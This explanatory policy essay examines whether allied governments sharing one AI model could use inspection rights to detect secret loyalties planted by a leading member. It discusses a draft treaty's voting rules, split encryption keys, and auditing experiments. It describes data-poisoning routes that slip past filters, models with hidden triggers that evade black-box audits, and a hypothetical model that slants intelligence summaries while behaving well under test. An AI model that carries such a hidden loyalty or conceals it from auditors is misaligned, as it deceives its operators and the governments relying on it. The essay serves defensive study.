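# Mutual inspection among allied governments as a check on tampering with shared AI models

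## Secret loyalties in a shared model, and what partners could do about them

Several allied governments could pool their money, computing power and staff to build one advanced AI model that they would all use for intelligence analysis, military planning and ordinary office work. The member with the most chips, engineers or votes (the leading member) would have the best chance to secretly train the model to favour its own government. One possible safeguard is mutual inspection, in which each member has the right to examine the data, the code and the finished model, so that a government tempted to tamper must consider that its partners might find out.

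No governments are jointly building a shared AI model. The idea is found only in proposals, such as *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which contains a draft treaty. Two recent initiatives concern rules and oversight instead. At a closed-door G7 lunch in June 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but no binding outcome followed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Three months later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes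 frontier AI control call*). With no joint project to study, evidence on whether mutual inspection would work has to come from written plans, experiments in which researchers plant hidden behaviour in models, and older technologies that states shared, sold or inspected, such as cipher machines and nuclear plants.

### How a model is made, and where a government could interfere

A modern AI model consists of layers of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the model gradually picks up whatever patterns in the data improve its performance. Programmers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so tampering is harder to find than in ordinary software, where a reviewer can read the hostile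 code.

To build a model, developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and write programs to filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, they run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to turn this data into a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model with less computing and a good deal of human labour. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied. Engineers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests, and release it. Developers often continue fine-tuning after release, so the model a ministry uses may differ from the one it approved months earlier.

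A leading member could interfere at almost any of these points, though some would work much better than others. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks the main routes. Even outsiders can reach the pre-training data by planting text on public websites. In an experiment the report cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of up to 13 billion weights a hidden trigger. But whoever plants the text cannot know whether it will get through the filters, and it is unclear whether such a crude method could produce anything more complex than a trigger.

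Post-training is the better stage for tampering by a government that already has control. Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it takes inside access, which a leading member has from the start. Its engineers can study the filters and write material that passes them, and developers probably vet this data less strictly than text from the open internet. The material also need not look suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even though it had an exact description of the attack.

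The leading member could also leave the official training run alone, train a doctored version elsewhere and swap in its weights before release. A fairly simple defence is for the partners to take a digital fingerprint of the approved weights, a short string that changes if the weights change, and regularly compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use. A match proves that nobody has altered the model since approval, but it doesn't show how the approved weights were produced.

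Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that a secret loyalty is most likely to survive if the attacker adds it at the end of training, because no later training can then wear it away. But developers keep updating their models, so an attacker can't count on any round of training being the last. Each update may weaken a loyalty planted earlier, but it also gives attackers another chance to plant one. Partners who inspect a model at launch therefore learn little about the version that exists after three more rounds of fine-tuning.

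### What counts as a secret loyalty

Researchers now use the definition from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The favoured actor, called the principal, may be a company, an executive or a nation-state.

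Disclosure and intent both matter for a shared model. If the project's published rules required the model to side with one member, the loyalty would be open, and the partners could read the rule and object to it. Intent is harder to establish. A model trained mostly on American text may lean towards American positions without anybody planning it, and from the outside this could look the same as a deliberate loyalty. In July 2025, for example, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, reports that xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origin. A government whose favouritism came to light could offer the same explanation, and a partner that had seen only the model's answers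 would struggle to refute it.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. A narrow loyalty activates only when the model receives a particular password or signal, while a model with a broad one checks every interaction for a chance to help the principal. Action space breadth is the range of actions the model may then take, from one fixed in advance to whatever it judges most useful.

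In a hypothetical case, five governments share a model that condenses each day's intelligence reports into a two-page summary, and the leading member falls out with a partner over a gas field. If the model's secret loyalty is narrow on both dimensions, it reacts only to reports with a certain file code and omits them from the summary. If the loyalty is broad, the model needs no code. It infers from context that two members are in dispute and chooses case by case how to favour the leading member, for example by putting its survey data first, describing the partner's as unconfirmed, or leaving out an awkward intercept. It behaves impeccably if the questions look like a test. Any one of these summaries could pass for the work of a competent analyst in a hurry, and ministers in the other four countries would read several hundred of them in a year.

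Banerjee and Aarne use "secret loyalty" only for the broad kind that needs no trigger, and call the narrow kind a backdoor. Kwon and colleagues use the term for both. Their wider usage fits the problem of allied governments better, since a missing report harms the partner whichever mechanism caused it.

Researchers have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a chosen politician, but only when the user showed signs of holding extreme views. Auditors did somewhat better when they knew which politician the model favored, though detection stayed low. Checking the training data worked better. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anyone could build broad secret loyalties with current methods. Banerjee expects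 secret loyalties to become a serious risk within a few years, chiefly because AI systems are taking over AI research. A secretly loyal model that helps train its successor could pass on its loyalty without further human effort.

### Why partners would look where the leading member would not

The main argument for allied inspection starts from a problem inside a single country. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman (2026) point out in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay for the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, that the US executive branch has every reason to catch a model that favours an AI company or a foreign state, but no such reason to search for one that favours the executive. Yet all the institutions now able to test the most advanced models are part of that branch, and their test results are classified.

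The executive also has much influence over the companies. It grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces antitrust law and buys the companies' products. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Dillingham and colleagues add that nobody would have to give an improper order, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it would like.

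Their remedy is an evaluator that answers to Congress. That might protect Americans from a model loyal to their president, but it would do much less for an ally. A congressional evaluator has little motive to look for a model that favours the United States over Canada or Japan, since Congress's constituents might well expect to gain from it. The partner governments have the motive to look because they would lose. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, comes close to this argument in recommending that several government bodies, "ideally" including allied nations, oversee any centralised AI project. The draft treaty relies on a similar motive, as members will probably demand checks because each fears disempowerment by the others.

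Partners' second advantage is that they know whom to suspect. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals worldwide and argues that such a short list helps defenders, who can test for each name in turn. In a joint project, the obvious suspects are the member governments. An inspector could give the model the same dispute twice, swapping the two countries' names the second time, and check whether the summary favors a different position.

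Motive may not be enough, though, because partners could lack the skill to find secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues warn that a single centralised project would understand how to plant and detect loyalties far better than anyone outside it. They also warn that its audits of itself would be unreliable, partly because the AI systems doing the auditing might be disloyal too. Partners that used the shared model to check itself would have the same problem, so they would need their own tools and experts. Partners could also lack rival models to compare with. Banerjee proposes having models from several companies check each other's work, arguing that one principal is unlikely to have corrupted them all. A joint project would remove that check if it replaced its members' other advanced models.

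Inspection also creates a risk. Dillingham and colleagues observe that the access that lets a government verify a model could also let it shape the model. If five governments can reach the weights and the training code, any of them can try to steal or alter them, and the leading member could sincerely cite this as a reason to keep its partners out.

### Three rights and four conditions

Partners could ask for three rights, the most obvious of which is the right to inspect. Its value depends on the depth of access. With black-box access, a partner can only question the model and read its answers. With white-box access, it can examine the weights and the computations inside the model. Davidson and colleagues would also give auditors the training data, the code of the training algorithms, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and relevant logs. They reason that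 planting a loyalty may take quite specific techniques, which are much easier to spot in full records than in the finished model. Partners would also need to check the software around the model. In one experiment that Kwon and colleagues cite, 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety filter.

Full records would also let the partner do a replay, which means running recorded training steps again and checking that they produce the declared weights. A replay can expose a swapped model or a training step missing from the records, but not poison in the declared data, because it would reproduce the poison's effects.

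For that, a partner would want the right to train its own separate version of the model, using data and code that it has chosen or checked itself. Independent retraining gives the partner a model to compare with the shared one and to fall back on if trust breaks down. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and many partners would presumably have joined the project because they could not afford that alone.

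The third right is to withdraw and take money, staff, chips and perhaps a copy of the model. A partner that cannot leave can do little about a damning inspection report except complain. A partner's leverage over the leading member depends on what the project would lose if it left, so a country that makes essential chip-making equipment would have more leverage than one that contributes 2% of the budget.

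These rights are meant to make tampering unattractive in the first place. Deterrence, as Banerjee puts it, takes both a credible ability to detect and a credible response. Among allies each half can fail in two ways, which gives four conditions:

1. **Partners get access.** A right on paper is not enough if the leading member can plead national security at the door, or show inspectors a different model from the one it runs.
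2. **They detect the tampering.** They also need evidence good enough to rule out an accident, a rogue employee or a foreign hacker, since the leading member will suggest all of these.
3. **They act on it.** A partner that relies on the leading member for its defence, or has come to rely on the model, may prefer to say nothing.
4. **Acting hurts the tamperer.** Exposure or withdrawal has to cost the leading member more than the loyalty is worth to it.

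The check fails if any one of the steps fails. Excellent detection tools do not help a partner whose inspectors never see the training data, or whose ministers would suppress the finding. The leading member must also expect all four steps to hold before it decides whether to tamper. How likely discovery must be to deter it depends on what it stands to gain and what it would lose if its partners found out.

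## A draft treaty for a joint AGI project

Unlike most plans for a joint project, the draft treaty that Forethought published in January 2026 is specific enough to test how it would hold up if a government tried to cheat. It names the members, fixes their votes and specifies where the computers would be. It would create an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The author presents the draft as a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

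The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Members put in capital and voted according to how much they used the network. It reached every continent by 1969, and governments owned it until 2001.

The new organisation would have nine founding members, with the United States as the leading member. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on their firms. The draft leaves out Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, so that China might one day agree to join as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies, such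 as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

The draft does address favouritism. Members would agree on constraints for the "model spec", the document that describes how the model should behave, such as that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. A government caught favouring itself could not then claim that the rules allowed it. But a secret loyalty would not appear in the model spec, so partners could find nothing wrong with the document and still be using a model that someone had trained to behave differently. They would have to check the training itself, and whether they could do so depends largely on who wins the votes.

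### Counting the votes

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The draft reserves 10% for all countries "in good standing", roughly those that have neither trained large models without permission nor attacked a member. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares too, but theirs would carry no votes.

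Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with its 52%, could make them alone. Major decisions need more than a simple majority. These are the choice of contractor, the constraints on the model spec, when to deploy a model or release its weights, commercial licences, who may join, who is in good standing, amendments to the treaty, and enforcement. The list does not include the choice of training data or auditors, so the United States could decide alone what data the contractor uses, who examines the model, how long they get and what they may look at.

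A government that held a majority of the votes and wanted to tamper with a shared model would use that majority well beforehand, perhaps to appoint a respectable auditor with a narrow brief, rather than put the tampering itself to a vote.

The proposal contains two different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The treaty text in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The difference may be a slip, but it affects how much support the United States needs. Under the summary's rule, it needs five of its eight partners, so any four of them can block a decision. Under the appendix's rule, the support it needs depends on how many of the other shares carry votes.

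| Who holds the other shares | Points of equity that vote | US share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all 23 points on sale | 100 | 52.0% |
| Countries buy all 23, but the reserved 10 carry no votes | 90 | 57.8% |
| Companies buy all 23 | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy all 23, and the reserved 10 carry no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

If companies bought all 23 points, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, just above the two thirds it needs to pass every major decision alone, including amendments to the treaty. The same would be true on the project's first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 points. The US share would fall below two thirds as soon as other countries had bought more than one point.

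The reserved shares could widen that margin a good deal. The draft lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members receive beyond those for non-members in good standing, which suggests that non-members' reserved shares would carry no votes. If none of the 10 reserved points carried votes, the United States would start with 77.6% of the votes, and other countries would have to buy more than 11 points before it needed anyone else's support.

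The draft also does not specify whether the two-thirds threshold counts all equity or only the votes cast. If it counts all equity, the United States always needs another 14.7 points, nearly as many as the other eight founders hold together. If it counts only the votes cast, the United States wins alone whenever the countries voting against it hold 26 points or fewer. Even with all 100 points voting, the eight partners would need more than 18 points from countries outside the founding group to block a major decision, so their only dependable veto is the rule that the appendix omits.

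The United States, by contrast, has a veto in every version, since the other members together never have more than 48 points. Enforcement is a major decision, and the draft does not bar an accused member from voting. The United States could therefore block a penalty even if its partners had proved that it tampered with the model. It could also block a later amendment to add a right of inspection that they had failed to get at the start.

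Intelsat's founding treaty, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), had a better rule for this. For fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. Selling shares to companies cannot weaken such a rule, because the margin is added to whatever the largest member holds. The fourteen also included technical and practical matters, such as the type of satellite, the budget and the award of contracts. For some of these, the margin fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely, but the United States still needed another member's support.

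According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States accepted Intelsat's terms while holding about 60% of the votes and a large technical lead. Members took most decisions unanimously, and a later agreement capped the US share at 40%. So a dominant country has accepted stricter voting rules than the AGI draft contains, though for a technology with much less military value.

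### What the partners could check

The draft gives partners no express right to inspect the project's training. The satellite treaty's members had free access to all inventions, technical data and information, and could leave on three months' notice once they had settled their bills. The AGI draft grants no equivalent access and has no withdrawal clause.

The draft treaty requires only its members to submit to oversight. A member that wants to train its own model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations must get the project's approval and let the project verify that the model will not be able to automate AI research. To train such a model, Japan would have to open its data centre to the project, but the treaty would not require the project's contractor to open its records to Japan. The clause also makes independent retraining harder. Approval of outside training runs is not on the list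 of major decisions, so the United States could refuse a partner's request with its ordinary majority.

Partners have some useful leverage because deployment is a major decision. If the founders' rule applies, four of them could withhold their consent until they had seen the training data and the logs. That would amount to a right of inspection, but they would have to win it again for every model, when their own ministries were impatient to use it. It is unclear from the draft whether fine-tuning after release counts as a new deployment. If fine-tuning does not count, a leading member could wait for the partners' approval and plant the loyalty in the first update.

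It is also unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. If it does not, a disloyal model could pass its loyalty to several successors before the partners vote on a release.

The contractor matters as much as the votes. At least half of the computing would be in the United States, and the companies the proposal suggests as contractors are American or belong to American firms. A US government that wanted the model to be loyal to it could approach a few people at the company without bringing anything before the other members. Davidson et al.'s *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends dividing the work so that nobody controls all of it, a defence the treaty could have borrowed. One team writes the model spec, another writes the code that turns it into training data, and a third runs the training, with several people reviewing all the code. The paper addresses tampering by a company's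 own executives, but a joint project could also staff the teams from different countries. American engineers could then tamper with the model only if their Dutch or Korean colleagues missed it or joined in.

### Kill switches and divided keys

The proposal's two technical safeguards address the separate danger that the United States might openly seize the project once it has built AGI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down.

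A kill switch works as a threat against an open seizure, but it is much weaker against a secret loyalty, because nobody knows there is a reason to use it. If the loyalty were discovered, the switch would matter more. Since the United States can veto any formal penalty, shutting down the machines may be the only sanction its partners could impose without its consent. Doing so would also cut off their own service and might invite retaliation, so they might hesitate to do it over a few slanted summaries. The switch would not affect copies of the weights that someone had already moved elsewhere.

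The United States might well refuse such switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, acknowledges this in a footnote and describes a milder idea from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy its own. If the other founders destroyed theirs, the American half would still be running. That would be more than enough to plant a loyalty in a model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

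The second safeguard is to encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that nobody can decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agree. Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a standard way of dividing a key. The key is a large number. A computer draws a random curve whose height at zero equals that number, and gives each of the nine founders one other point on the curve. Just as two points determine a straight line, six determine a curve of the type used here (a polynomial of degree five). Any six founders can therefore reconstruct the curve and read off the key, while five founders who pool their points learn nothing about it, because every possible key still fits. The United States would need five partners to decrypt the weights, provided it could not keep a copy of the key when the computer first generated it, so partners would want to watch that step closely.

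This protects weights in storage. It would stop the leading member from secretly taking out the approved model, altering it and putting it back. But a chip has to read the weights to use or adjust them, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for training a large model. So the weights stay readable in the machines' memory during training, when it is the engineers' job to change them. If one of the nine governments had a loyalty planted in the model at that stage, the corrupted model would go into the vault and all nine would guard it.

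Ordinary use raises the same difficulty, since a model that answers questions all day must stay decrypted throughout. The founders would have to either approve every new copy and update, which would be slow, or let the data centres keep the key, which would defeat the purpose. Some chips can decrypt data inside a sealed area that the owner of the machine cannot read. This makes theft harder, but it would not stop the chip from running a poisoned training programme.

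Divided keys can even hinder inspection. A partner that suspected tampering and wanted white-box access to the stored weights would need five other founders to agree, and the United States could block the request with the support of three allies.

Chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature would be a better check on tampering. Belfield (2024) describes them in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* as a way to make smuggled chips useless. In a joint project, they would also let each partner veto a run before it began and ask to see the data and code before approving it. The partner would need time and experts to evaluate that material, and every fine-tuning job would need signatures too. Neither draft works out how to meet these requirements.

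### Would a coalition restrain its strongest member?

Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single democracy, partly because its members fear one another. The other reason is that few leaders of democracies want to become autocrats, so a project that follows the median leader is much safer than one that follows a single leader, who may be the exception. If, for illustration, one leader in twenty had such ambitions, independently of the others, a single-country project would have a 5% chance of being led by a would-be autocrat. The chance that at least five of nine leaders had the same ambitions would be about 1 in 30,000.

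This calculation gives every leader one vote, but the United States would hold 52% of the votes in the project. The median vote would therefore always be American, and the project would follow the American president on everything except major decisions. The argument also covers only would-be autocrats, who are rare. Leaders who want a shared model to favor their own country in a trade dispute are presumably much more common, and a president who respected every election result could still want that.

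A companion note, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), gives a simpler argument for involving several governments: if one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. This works only if the others notice. The note also expects the project's board to have the final say wherever the model's written principles are unclear. The draft treaty doesn't list settling unclear points as a major decision, so the United States might be able to bias the model openly, one interpretation at a time, without giving it a secret loyalty.

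Partners would have the most bargaining power before they signed, so that would be the best time to insist on inspection rights. Forethought imagines the other democracies forming a bloc first and then bargaining with the United States. They could threaten to withhold chip-making machines, to sell them to China instead, or to ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. The author thinks these threats could work even if they were not very credible, because the treaty would require so little of the United States, which "still controls the vast majority of what happens". Each inspection right would require more of the United States, so the threats would have to be more credible.

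### One project or several

Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, would avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because such a project makes secret loyalties easier to hide and more damaging.

Tampering becomes easier to hide as outsiders fall behind. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software advances alone will deliver three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If that happened inside a joint project, an auditor with four-month-old tools would be as far behind as someone using three-year-old methods today. The draft treaty makes this worse because members give up training their own frontier models and would have to borrow auditing tools from the project they were auditing.

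A hidden loyalty would do more damage in a joint project because the ministries and armed forces of all nine founders would use models from the same supplier. With several projects, models could check one another, and an army could buy from more than one supplier, so that no single corrupted supplier would be enough for a coup.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a single project could also reduce racing, leave more money for safety and better protect the weights from foreign theft. If governments do centralise, they advise limiting the project, for example by licensing several companies to adapt and sell its models, and having legislators, courts and any allies oversee it. They mention the Quebec Agreement, the wartime pact that set up a US, British and Canadian committee on the atomic bomb, as one way to spread decisions between countries. They and the treaty's author agree that allies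 should watch a single project but disagree about whether to create one, though the treaty's author admits in a footnote to having become more hesitant about the idea.

For an allied government, the number of projects matters less than the number of governments with power over them. Four rival American companies may well expose tampering by one another's executives, but they are a weaker safeguard against models loyal to Washington, because the same government licenses, regulates and pays all four. A comparable model built outside American jurisdiction, such as one from a partnership of mid-sized powers, would help a German inspector more, but the draft treaty would require its members to get the project's permission before they built one. As a compromise, the project could hire two contractors in different countries and have each audit the other's model. The draft allows for more than one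 company, but this would be enormously expensive.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI to publicly traded companies instead of a treaty organisation. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, which would give them votes and dividends. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres on their soil if the host country broke its promises. But owning shares would not in itself let them read the training data.

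### An allied partnership without votes

In the same paper as the signature-controlled chips, Belfield proposes an allied project in which the United States would make the decisions and its allies would be consulted or merely notified. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Belfield expects weighted voting to fail because it risks either deadlock or the US government being outvoted. Belfield considers the F-35 fighter jet a closer precedent than CERN, since the allies share the cost while the United States gets first access.

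Partners would be worse off in votes than under the draft treaty, but they might still see more. Belfield argues that a joint project would have to tell its members when a training run will take place, how long it will last, how much computing it will use and which datasets go into it. A list of datasets reveals far less than the data itself, but an inspector could compare it with the records. Belfield also considers sending the finished weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, so that they can run and adapt the model themselves. A partner with a copy could examine the weights whenever it liked, without asking five other governments for their parts of a key. However, spies would have more places to steal the weights from.

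Belfield also argues that a secret project becomes harder to hide as the joint one grows, because a rival effort of the same size would be too expensive to conceal. That reasoning applies to a second large training run, but not to adding a few thousand poisoned examples to the post-training data, which costs next to nothing.

The United States has to keep most of its allies more or less content in this scheme, because they can raise objections and can always leave. Belfield ranks an allied project above a private or a purely national one for safety and resistance to misuse, but last for feasibility, and accepts that it could reduce the number of leading projects from perhaps four to one. An ally that left after that would have no comparable supplier. A threat to leave would be strongest coming from the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML.

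## What auditors found in models with planted loyalties

To measure how useful a right to inspect would be, AI researchers have one group plant a hidden behaviour in a model and a second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model that secretly pursued high scores in training, even when these came from flaws in the scoring. Three of the four teams uncovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

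Later exercises have had mixed results. In one that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed in tests. At Anthropic, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent work together to examine five models. The pair identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag the two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained those three to hide their sabotage, and a government that tampered with its allies' model would presumably try harder to conceal the tampering.

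### Talking to the model

None of those models favoured a government or a politician. The experiment closest to an ally's problem is in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Its models encouraged extreme acts that would help a chosen politician, provided the user already held extreme views. Lamerton and Roger built them in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. When a conversation met the condition, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 1 conversation in 40 when the condition was missing, and at most 1 in 100 when the user favoured a different politician, so someone using the model for ordinary work would have had no reason to suspect it.

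The researchers audited each model at five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that they can have secret loyalties. At the third, the auditor also knew what triggered the model's loyalty, but not whom it favoured. At the fourth, the auditor knew whom it favoured but not the trigger, and at the fifth, the auditor knew both.

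The auditors ran five fixed tests. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the first words of its reply for it to continue, started its private notes in the same way, had it continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and let it write both the user's side of the conversation and its own. Each test produced 30 answers per model. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty in whichever test worked best.

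| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| What sets this loyalty off | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty favours | 10% | 17% | 13% |

The 17% came from simply asking and is only five answers out of 30, so the differences between the three sizes mean little. The zeros in the third row are more interesting. They are for auditors who knew the trigger but not the politician, whereas auditors who knew the politician had some success.

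This is fairly good news for allies. A partner in a joint project starts in the fourth row because its suspects are the other member governments, whereas a company testing its model for loyalty to anyone starts in the second. But naming "the United States" as a suspect may be too broad. Lamerton and Roger's models served one politician and refused to do the same for comparable figures, so a loyalty to a particular president, party or intelligence service might not show up when an inspector asks about the country.

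A 17% rate can still expose a loyalty, because an auditor needs only one revealing answer. If each answer had a one-in-six chance of giving the loyalty away, 30 answers would almost certainly include at least one that did. But a partner would find it hard to recognise that answer without knowing which loyalty had been planted. Lamerton and Roger had planted the loyalty themselves and checked every suspicious answer against it.

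The researchers also used Petri, an Anthropic tool in which an AI model improvises whole conversations with the model being tested. At the first four levels, Petri could not reliably distinguish models with planted loyalties from clean ones. At the fifth, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the clean version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the version with the planted loyalty did. An inspector without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong one.

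Swapping names could in principle get around this. When the auditors knew both the politician and the condition, the fixed tests produced loyal answers 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other politicians. When they knew only the politician, Petri's results showed no meaningful difference between the names. A partner that swapped one country's name for another's might therefore see two fair summaries, unless it also happened to test the condition that triggers the loyalty.

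These findings all concern narrow loyalties. Inspectors would have many more chances to notice a model that favoured one government in every conversation, and Banerjee and Aarne expect standard evaluations to catch an open political bias fairly easily. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson wrote that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty at the time, but that this could change as models become better at keeping secrets.

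### Searching for the trigger

A partner that knows which principal to suspect still has to find the trigger that activates the model's loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible trigger, and comparing how often the model behaves loyally. Testing the draft treaty's nine founding members against 1,000 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 9 × 1,000 × 20 = 180,000 conversations.

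Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive for even a moderately broad list of possibilities. But a government could probably afford 180,000 conversations, and if the leading member's eight partners divided the work evenly, each would run 22,500.

Listing the possible triggers is a bigger problem than the cost of testing them. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors that activate only when two conditions both hold. A thousand triggers form 499,500 pairs, which would raise the total to about 90 million conversations. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, no auditor's list will include it. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, checking each principal also takes a lot of work, because defenders have to distinguish systematic favouritism from noise.

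Larger searches also produce more false positives. Suppose a clean model gives a loyal-looking answer in 5% of conversations. With 20 conversations for each of the 9,000 combinations in the smaller search, about 23 combinations would produce five or more such answers by chance. A loyalty that appeared in 40% of conversations would still stand out, with about eight such answers out of 20, but a weaker one might not. Lamerton and Roger trained three further models on data with a smaller share of poison. In Petri's audits, the loyalty surfaced in 3 of 100 conversations with one of these models and in none with the other two.

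### More than a chat window

"Black-box access" can mean several things, and partners would benefit from agreeing on which kind they are getting. Sheshadri and colleagues compared these kinds of access on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each of 14 hidden behaviours in four versions. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what members of a joint project would fear from one another. An AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

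With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58% by using a second AI model to write large batches of text fragments, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Two similar tools, one of which let the investigator write the first words of the model's answer, reached 52% and 53%. None of these tools requires the model's weights, but they all require more than the chat interface that a ministry's staff would use. A treaty that promised partners only "access to the model" could leave them with just the chat interface.

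Some of the models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, which resembles a loyalty that depends on who is asking. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and tools for examining the model's internals did not help. When the researchers let the model write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

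Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group future frontier models will resemble. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might do better. But the scoring was generous, because one correct guess out of ten counted as a success, and a government could hardly accuse an ally on that basis.

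### Reading the training data and code

Lamerton and Roger had more success inspecting the training data than the model. They gave an AI monitor 100 random conversations from each training set and had it rate how worrying each one was, from 1 to 5. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When a sixteenth was poisoned, 3 of 5 were, and when a thirty-second was, 1 of 3. They point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

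The monitor missed many poisoned conversations. Random samples of 100 would contain about 12, 6 and 3 of them at those three levels, so it probably gave the top rating to fewer than half each time. It also gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample. These numbers are too small to establish reliable rates, but they suggest how much work is involved. If the same rates held for a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the monitor would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 20,000 clean ones. Ten people who each read 100 documents a day could review them in about four weeks, which is tedious but well within a government's means.

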